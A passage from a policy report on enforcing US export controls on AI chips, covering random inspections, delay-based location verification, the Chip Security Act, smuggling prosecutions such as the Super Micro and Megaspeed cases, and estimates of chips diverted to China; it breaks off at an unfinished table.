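A visit or video call shows where the chips were that day, but the owner may move them the following week, so timing also matters. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can prepare. The argument is sound, though Rehman disclaims any legal experience.

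### How many chips to check

The arithmetic behind the registry audit described earlier applies to any random check of chips. If a share *d* of the listed chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance of finding a missing chip.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed |
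|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of chips. A sample of 299 works about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. But the required size grows quickly as the missing share shrinks, so sampling detects large diversions well and small ones poorly.

It also matters whether inspectors sample chips or buildings. Suppose a country has 100 data centers with 1,000 chips each, and one of them has sent all its chips to China. Inspectors who visit five data centers at random have only a 5 percent chance of picking the empty one. If they instead pick 299 chips at random from a national list, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips, but they could have to visit nearly all 100 buildings to check them.

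Random return requests solve this by bringing the chips to the inspector. BIS picks serial numbers from a registry like the one described earlier, and each chip's owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there confirm the chip's identity and send it back. Because the deadline is short, a chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country. An owner who misses the deadline can expect questions or an inspection.

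Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to the work data centers already do when chips fail. At an American supercomputing center with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips per year. At that rate, data centers in a country with a million chips would replace 4,500 a year, and 299 requests would add little to their work. In a country with 100,000 chips, they would replace only about 450, and the requests would add about two-thirds to that number. BIS could lend owners spare chips to reduce the disruption, but it would have to buy and store them.

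A chip can be late without having been smuggled. If honest owners miss the deadline 2 percent of the time, BIS should expect about six late chips among 299 even if nobody has diverted any. It would need enough staff to investigate all six, because if it ignored them, smugglers would learn that lateness has no consequences.

### Measuring distance by delay

Delay checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A check works like this:

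1. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers from the server for every millisecond the round trip takes.

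Real replies are slower than this ideal because cables take detours, and routers and the chip need time to process messages. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. This is tolerable in Malaysia because Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is over 1,900 kilometers from Johor. A reply from Hainan to a server in Johor would take at least 19 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond reply rules out China, although it doesn't show which city the chip is in. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a reply there would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China, and BIS would need servers very close to the data centers.

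A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, because it may mean that the chip has moved or just that the network is busy. Checking from several servers can narrow down the location, and repeating the checks can catch a moment when the network is quiet, but a chip that always replies slowly needs to be inspected.

A missing response is also ambiguous. The method can't reach chips in a warehouse or on a ship, so it can't detect diversion between export and installation. A chip that doesn't respond may also be broken, or part of a secure system that its owner keeps off the internet. At the failure rate mentioned above, about 450 chips would fail each year in a country with 100,000. That is more than half the 758 H100s that BIS treats as significant when a data center serves Chinese companies, so owners would need to account for their failed chips.

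*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper IAPS also first published, estimate under $1 million for developing the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The lower estimate presumably assumes far fewer servers. Even at the higher estimate, a network serving a million chips would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year, while each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

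Developers have built a basic prototype that works on Nvidia's H100. It shows that an existing chip can respond to such checks, but not how often the checks would fail across thousands of data centers. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. That is easier than tracking exported chips, because Google controls the buildings and has no reason to falsify the locations.

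Delay checks can fail if someone tampers with the network, takes control of a landmark server or obtains a chip's secret key. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this but rate the checks "high", which they define as difficult for all three kinds of opponent to evade. "Medium" seems more appropriate against a state, at least until someone has seriously tried to defeat a working system. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of stored keys. They report up to 100 percent accuracy in re-identifying chips, but only in small-scale tests.

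The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* offers a good defense of imperfect checks. Someone who diverts a large data center's worth of chips has to make many thousands of them appear to be somewhere else at every check. This is much harder than hiding one chip, and a large cluster matters more.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips. Nvidia told Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing location checks based on communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's own servers, starting with Blackwell chips.

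The software helps honest customers keep track of their hardware, but it provides only weak evidence against dishonest ones because installing it is optional and the chip's owner controls the computer it runs on. It would work for export enforcement only if Nvidia made the check a condition of sale and BIS could see the results.

Nvidia has been vague about whether the software could help against smuggling. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the bill's location requirement. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. "Infeasible" is hard to defend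 for basic location tracking, since Nvidia says its software can identify the country a chip is in, though "untested" is a fair description of tracking that has to withstand a determined smuggler.

### A radio inside the chip package

In November 2026, engineers at Texas A&M University proposed a stricter system that would stop a chip from working outside approved places. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip. Each approved data center would have its own small 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company rather than by the chips' owner. The chip would answer timed checks through that cell, and each check it passed would give it a short-lived permit to keep computing. If the permit expired, the chip would stop until it passed another check.

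The radio bypasses the owner's computers and network equipment, which make reply times uneven. The more reply times vary, the more delay the verifier has to allow for chips in the approved area, which makes it easier for chips outside the area to pass. In simulations using a 5G mode designed for fast, reliable messages, nearly all replies from chips in the approved area fell within a range of 2.6 milliseconds. At 100 kilometers per millisecond, this leaves about 260 kilometers of uncertainty. The simulated system rejected every reply from a chip 300 kilometers outside the area. With ordinary 5G, the chip had to be 2,000 kilometers outside for the system to reject every reply.

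The designers set the time limit so that one in a thousand replies from compliant chips fails. The system flags a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. A compliant chip would average one failure, and if failures are independent, its chance of reaching nine is about one in a million. If a million chips are each checked every ten minutes, 1,000 checks per chip take about a week, so the system would wrongly flag roughly one chip a week.

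These results all come from simulations of one chip in an otherwise idle cell. In a real data center, thousands of chips would share the cell, and their failures would often coincide, for instance when the equipment breaks down. Such a breakdown could also halt every chip in an honest data center. The engineers designed a way to check the chip's cell against the phone company's records but did not simulate it. Existing chips don't have the radio, so the system could at best cover future generations.

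### Checking the customer

A chip can be at its licensed location and still be used by an unauthorized customer. A delay check can't show whether the chip is at a Malaysian bank or at a Chinese-owned company across the street, so someone has to investigate the buyer.

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation and financial statements. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald want them to ask for the full chain of ownership, major shareholders, directors, the intended use and the address of each data center. Commercial software would compare the names with US sanctions and export blacklists and look for links in company records. The exporter would file a standard form with BIS, confirming who owns the customer and explaining how the exporter resolved any red flags.

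A check of this kind might have found that the owner of New Matrix, the company with the empty office, was linked to a blacklisted fund. But it depends on company records, which may be missing, out of date or deliberately confusing. The check also takes place before the sale, so if a Chinese company buys the customer a year later, the exporter won't find out unless it checks again.

An audit can show whether exporters do these checks. BIS would require a report on every customer that buys more than a set number of chips in a year, with a risk rating and the auditor's findings. The exporter decides which customers have exceeded that number, and a dishonest exporter could leave one out. BIS could catch some omissions by automatically comparing the reports with licenses and shipping records. But as described earlier, it has no export filing for chips shipped straight from Taiwan, so the comparison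 would miss some of the sales that matter most.

### Checking what the chips do

Use is the hardest of the three to verify. A seller can compare a customer's stated purpose with its business and look more closely at, for example, a small biology laboratory that orders thousands of AI chips. But a front company with a plausible business passes easily, so Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as low. They also concede that some of the worst uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing power. Checks limited to big customers would miss those uses.

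Cloud providers can report more. For each customer, an auditor can estimate the total work done with a formula:

operations = peak speed × utilization × time × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's program achieves. Suppose a customer rents 700 H100s for 90 days, each with a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the chips perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and at 20 percent they perform half as many. Providers that rent out whole machines may not know the utilization, so their estimate of the total operations could easily be off by a factor of two.

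BIS's threshold for rented computing power depends on speed, which is simpler to audit than total work. An auditor can read the provider's logs to see how many chips of each type it assigned to each customer. To catch customers that split their orders across providers, the providers would have to share information, as American banks already can when they suspect money laundering.

Neither figure shows what the customer was computing. Software can recognize AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, in data centers where nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 1,000 train AI models, and the classifier gets 5 percent of each kind wrong. It would flag 950 training jobs and 450 others, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. Even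 a correct flag shows only that someone trained a model, which is legal for most customers.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

Several of these methods borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has checked nuclear material around the world for decades. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch stored material between visits. UN inspectors in Iraq similarly used remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines. Some nuclear sites combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around a guarded object, so a fake video alone would not be enough to fool inspectors.

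The main lesson comes from the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. In the 1980s, the agency concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Iraq did some of its weapons work at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly checked other buildings. They found nothing wrong with the declared material, and the world learned the scale of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then began to consider everything it knew about a country, including imports, research and satellite images, and to search for signs of undeclared work.

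A chip inspection has the same blind spot. BIS could confirm that every registered chip in Malaysia is present and still not know about an unregistered data center full of chips that smugglers bought elsewhere. Undeclared chips are also harder to find than undeclared enrichment, because they leave no distinctive trace like the uranium that enrichment can leave on surfaces.

The IAEA also decides in advance how much missing material matters. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might take, and inspectors plan their work to detect a loss of that size. BIS has set no such amount for chips, but it could start from its threshold for data centers serving Chinese companies. If 758 chips were missing in a country with 100,000 H100s, or 0.76 percent of the total, 394 random checks would give a 95 percent chance of detecting that at least one is missing. If the country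 had a million H100s, BIS would need nearly 4,000 checks for the same chance.

Ansari also draws a lesson from IAEA seals, which don't stop anyone from opening a container but show whether someone has. Ansari argues that chips should meet the same standard, because a state with a good laboratory can probably defeat any protection in a chip it physically holds. Evidence of tampering is enough if someone then investigates and the owner has something to lose.

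Combining methods helps if they can fail independently. If three independent checks each catch half of all diversions, together they catch 87.5 percent. But if all three rely on the same false list of chips, they may all fail at once. Unlike the IAEA's inspectors, who work under a treaty, BIS has no treaty right to enter data centers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and that Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

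In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips sent abroad. The definition is much broader than a tracking device and includes periodic inspections, delay checks, and written confirmations from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

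The amendment would also let the department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and make companies supply the information. This record could become the registry needed for return requests. The department could require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm, but it wouldn't have to, because the text uses "may".

The amendment does not direct the department to require hardware changes or features such as a remote off switch, both of which the Texas A&M system involves. The department would therefore probably begin with software and inspections, and could rely heavily on companies' own confirmations. If it did, the law would add little to the declarations that BIS already collects.

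The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include a team of inspectors, so private companies would have to do most of the checking.

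Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The negotiated defense bill, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bill goes next to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

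If the bill becomes law by the end of December with the June deadlines intact, the department would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and put the requirement into force by the end of the year. The June text covers chips exported, reexported or transferred after that, so a chip already installed in Johor could stay there unchecked unless its owner moved or sold it.

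### Objections to tracking chips

Trade associations say location checks need years of further review and testing on a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that nobody can test a system globally before deploying it. A sensible compromise would be to start with a few thousand chips in Malaysia and Singapore and publish the error rate. The June text allows this in principle, since it lets requirements differ by region.

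Security is a more serious concern. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that the Act would give hackers new ways to get in, and criticizes attaching it to the defense bill for cutting debate short. Any software that answers messages from outside adds some risk. The CAIS Action Fund points out that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so a location check would add little risk. The risk is small if the software can only sign a random number, but much larger if it can also switch chips off, because an attacker who took it over could shut down whole data centers.

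A delay check reveals little about the owner's work, since it measures distance without reading data or programs. A central record of every chip's location and user is more sensitive because foreign competitors and hackers would like to see it. Some countries also restrict what data companies may send abroad. Under the June text, the Commerce Department is to be flexible where such laws apply, but a country could still forbid its data centers to report to Washington.

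Foreign governments may object to checks even when no inspector enters their country. Beijing has denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Malaysia and Singapore have more reason to cooperate because they want the chips. They might accept checks more readily if their own officials ran the landmark servers and saw the results, though BIS would then have to trust those officials.

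Buyers who dislike tracking may also turn to suppliers that don't require it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Customers elsewhere could have similar worries, and Huawei could supply them once it can make enough chips. The June text lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if foreign chips seriously threaten American sales. It also calls for the department to assess whether chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries, which would give buyers something in return for being tracked.

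Nvidia argues that there is little smuggling to prevent. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled American products. But both have had to rely mostly on documents, informants and luck, so their findings are weak evidence of how much they have missed.

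## How smuggling cases were discovered

American prosecutors had charged people over more than $2.8 billion worth of AI chips and servers in just three cases by the time Nvidia spoke of "insignificant diversion" in October 2026. Juries may still reject these allegations. In a smaller case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to illegally exporting H100s and H200s, in a scheme that the Justice Department valued at $160 million or more.

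### From first shipment to first charge

In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals who ran a small company called ALX Solutions. According to Bangladesh Post's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* (2025), they are accused of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars between October 2022, when the chip controls began, and July 2025.

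The second California case concerns more than $300 million worth of servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer on 1 October 2026. The FBI alleges that he sold the equipment to the Chinese government. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, dates the indictment to 29 September and the alleged smuggling to 2023 and 2024. (The chips that Rajaraman and colleagues list from the case include Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale only in January 2025, so the period may be longer.)

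The biggest case involves the server maker Super Micro. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the sealed indictment to 17 March 2026, and a court made it public two days later. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that the indictment accused three people, including a co-founder of the company, of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators. The purchases began in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026).

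On 8 December 2026 prosecutors revised that indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that the servers went to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore company mentioned earlier. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and another defendant are at large.

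Much less is known about the Taiwanese case. China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (August 2026) reported that nine people in Keelung, whom it described as Nvidia employees, faced charges of smuggling Nvidia's B300 chips to China. The magazine did not give the chips' value or the dates of the smuggling. It also called these the first charges over the controls, although the Los Angeles case came a year earlier, so its other details need confirmation too. Nvidia's partners began delivering B300 systems in mid-2025, which limits how long the smuggling could have gone on.

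| Case | Alleged value | Alleged start | Charges | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 | August 2025 | about 34 months |
| Earthmade Computer | over $300 million | 2023 | September 2026 | 33 to 45 months |
| Super Micro | at least $2.5 billion | 2024 | March 2026 | 14 to 27 months |
| Keelung, Taiwan | not reported | mid-2025 or later | by August 2026 | about a year at most |

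Charges come later than discovery, because investigators need time to collect evidence and may let a scheme run while they watch it. Prosecutors in Los Angeles acted within weeks of the last alleged export, so investigators presumably knew about the scheme before it ended. In the Earthmade case, the payments that prosecutors cite had stopped almost two years before the indictment.

Nearly three years is a large part of an AI chip's useful life. Cloud companies write off their servers over about twice that time.

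The newer cases in the table have shorter delays, but this doesn't show that detection has improved. A scheme from 2025 that takes three years to surface can't appear in such a table until 2028. In a hypothetical example, 30 schemes begin in late 2025, and ten surface after one year, ten after two and ten after three. By late 2026 the public would know about only the first ten, and the average delay would seem to be one year.

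### The records behind the charges

An indictment sets out evidence of a crime, but that evidence may not be what first made someone suspicious. A tip to the FBI from a competitor or a bank may never appear in the court papers. The papers do show which records investigators could use.

In the Los Angeles case, export records showed at least 21 shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, ALX Solutions received its money from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the companies it was supposedly exporting to. Agents searched its office and seized the defendants' phones, which contained messages about shipping controlled chips. The department also found that nobody had applied for a license.

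That last piece of evidence exists only because the law requires a license. BIS also had access to the export filings all along, and could in principle have searched them for small companies that repeatedly shipped computer hardware to the same few places. A search by ECCN alone might have failed, since the department alleges that a shipment in December 2024 carried a false description.

Kovar reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods, so it is strange for two of them to pay a server seller more than $17 million a month. Prosecutors describe an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers.

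Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators in both California cases had to reconstruct the shipments from such records months or years later, because the chips themselves provided no information. In the Super Micro case, the dummy servers mentioned earlier allegedly passed American physical inspections. A clean inspection report therefore didn't mean that the chips were there, and it may even have delayed discovery by making the buyer look honest.

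All three American cases had strong ties to the United States. ALX Solutions and Earthmade were in California, and Bloomberg describes the Super Micro servers as assembled in the United States. These ties gave investigators export filings, American bank accounts or offices they could search. They would have had few of these if a foreign reseller had bought servers in Taiwan and shipped them straight to Malaysia. The prosecutions therefore reflect where American investigators can look more than where most smuggling takes place.

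Foreign resellers are liable under US law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine them on its own authority, but that a criminal case depends on the Justice Department getting the suspect extradited. If a defendant stays abroad, a court may never test the allegations against him.

Other governments have better access to some of this evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, the servers would contain about 7,300 chips.

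### The Megaspeed audit

Megaspeed attracted suspicion well before American prosecutors named it. The company started in 2023 and rented chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal then. Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that New York Times reporters visited the company's Singapore office in 2025, found only two employees, and were told that most of its directors were based in China.

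Bloomberg estimated from customs records that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026). The chips were worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. Dubitsky writes that they went to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, whose imports Malaysia's trade ministry was checking in November 2026. Culper Research, a short seller, had also published a report on Megaspeed's Chinese ties in May 2026. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Culper had reason to investigate thoroughly but also to exaggerate.

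In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but failed to find the other 50,000 (37 percent), which were worth about $1.7 billion at the average price.

An auditor can fail to find a chip for innocent reasons. The chip may be in storage or on its way to another site, or the auditor may have visited the wrong building. Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "counted every one".

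The difference between those two statements could be large. If "substantially" means 99 percent, 1,360 chips are still missing, while BIS's threshold for rented computing power is only 758 H100s.

Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but according to Grunewald, two of them said they had none of Megaspeed's machines. This is a reason to want more than Nvidia's summary, though it doesn't prove the report false, since an operator that only rents out floor space may not know who owns the machines. Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed and had an interest in finding them. The gap between the first and second counts also left time for chips to move. Nvidia could answer many of these doubts by publishing the number of chips it found at each site, the date of each visit, and how its staff confirmed the chips' identities.

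If most of the 50,000 chips were in warehouses, that also needs explaining, because a rental company earns nothing from them in storage. Megaspeed may have been waiting for data centers with enough power, a common problem in the industry.

Nvidia has also said it cut off Megaspeed in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that more chips arrived afterwards. Both accounts could be true if the later chips came from server builders or resellers, or if Megaspeed had ordered them before the cutoff.

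Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the company announced an inventory in November 2026 to account for all its restricted chips. The revised indictment came a month later. Megaspeed isn't one of the three defendants, but prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide server orders for Megaspeed and customers in China. If so, even a perfect count of the 136,000 chips might have missed those servers, because an auditor starting from Megaspeed's known imports has no reason to look for purchases in another company's name.

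### What Nvidia knew, and what it said

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. He added that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it in a backpack. According to prosecutors, the Los Angeles exports were then in their third year, Earthmade had received its $176 million, and the purchases in the Super Micro case had begun.

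The public didn't know about those cases yet, and Huang may not have either. But in February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that its government thought might contain Nvidia chips. The charges were only allegations, but they were a good reason not to say there was no evidence.

Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

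Huang's written testimony was more guarded about Nvidia's own role. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would divert them. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Shipping records can't disprove a statement about what someone believed. Export law sets a stricter test because it defines "knowledge" to include more than certainty, so what others told Nvidia matters a great deal. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told the company. A specific warning about Megaspeed would greatly weaken Huang's defense, particularly if Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed afterwards.

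Senator Ruben Gallego said that Nvidia had eventually put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, an unofficial transcript edited by Decoding Fox News (2026). Huang replied that ownership was not the reason and that, as far as he recalled, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. If he is right about the owner, the headquarters rule did not require a license for sales to Megaspeed. The date and reason for the listing would show when Nvidia itself became concerned.

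Huang wrote that he had realized that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee to oversee export controls. It's too early to know whether they will find cases that the old compliance team missed.

### Unknown buyers with enormous orders

Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more AI chips than its business seemed to need and still received them. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case, more than Thailand's data centers could easily have accommodated. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

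According to Chinese financing filings, a subsidiary of an online liquor seller sold banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which rents them to the Chinese model developer Moonshot AI inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, documents prepared for investors or lenders revealed a supply chain that export records had not.

A seller could have noticed some of these mismatches before delivery, since it knows the size of the order and can look up when the buyer was founded and what it does. A front company with a plausible business would pass this simple check, but several of these buyers had no obvious use for so many chips. If the allegations are true, sellers either skipped the check or sold the chips despite the mismatch.

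Other smugglers may be less conspicuous than these. Reporters and investigators are more likely to notice a tiny office with billions of dollars in orders than a real data center company that quietly sends a tenth of its chips to China. Such companies may be common and still be missing from the court records.

A young company isn't necessarily suspicious either. Huang told the Senate that at a 2023 dinner for new cloud customers in Southeast Asia, almost all the executives came from young companies. The AI boom has produced many legitimate businesses with few employees, short histories and large orders. Before shipping, a seller could ask such a buyer for a data center lease and a contract for enough electricity, and confirm them with the landlord and the power company.

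## Estimating how many chips have been diverted

Court cases cover only the schemes that someone has noticed, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. But the 90 percent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling could be anything from a secondary source of chips for China to a larger one than all the legal sources combined.

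### Converting different chips into H100s

Smugglers deal in several generations of chips, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Most researchers therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. An A100 can perform up to 624 trillion and an H100 about 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100. One case in Epoch AI's list involves 400 A100s, or 126 H100-equivalents.

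| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 2.3 |

Epoch AI's totals imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, probably because Epoch uses the speed of a faster version of the chip. That choice alone raises an estimate for a set of B200s by about a tenth.

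The unit also ignores memory, which matters a lot for the H20. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as only 220,000 H100-equivalents, which at 0.15 each implies about 1.5 million chips. By memory bandwidth, they would equal about 1.75 million H100s. Smuggled chips may therefore be a third of China's computing power for training models, but they are a much smaller share of its computing power for running them.

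Converting dollar values to chip counts is even less reliable. Epoch AI's list values 5,600 H100s in one case at $140 million, or $25,000 each. In another case, a broker sold 2,400 for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The second price was higher because it included servers and a smuggler's markup. A billion dollars' worth of smuggled H100s could therefore be 40,000 chips or 20,000.

### Adding up known cases

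The most direct method is to list every alleged case and add up the chips. Epoch AI's list for 2024 and 2025 comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents, and the chips that Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find at Megaspeed account for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up almost 90 percent of the total. If Nvidia did later find nearly all of Megaspeed's chips, the Megaspeed figure should be close to zero. Epoch AI also notes that the original Super Micro indictment explicitly placed only $510 million worth of servers in China, although prosecutors also alleged that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case went there.

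A stricter standard of evidence gives a very small total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only restricted Nvidia chips named explicitly in documents and trade data. It found 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million altogether, and at least 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes in about six months. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, since few smugglers name restricted chips on customs forms.

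Researchers estimate the total by dividing the value of known cases by the share of smuggling they think has been detected. If known cases amount to $2.5 billion, the total is $5 billion if investigators have caught half of all smuggling and $25 billion if they have caught a tenth. The same known cases are consistent with both totals, so the estimate depends largely on the share researchers assume.

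Epoch AI's central guess is that about 25 percent of smuggling has come to light, with a likely range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent). It based this partly on research into other crimes, which suggests that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but the rate for chips could be very different. Big schemes are probably easier to notice, so investigators could find a quarter of the schemes but half of the chips. But schemes from late 2025 have had little time to surface.

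A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation shows how much depends on this one guess. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the unlocated Megaspeed chips did. It then subtracts about 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Taking the midpoints of these ranges reduces the known cases from 282,000 to about 153,000 H100-equivalents.

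| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
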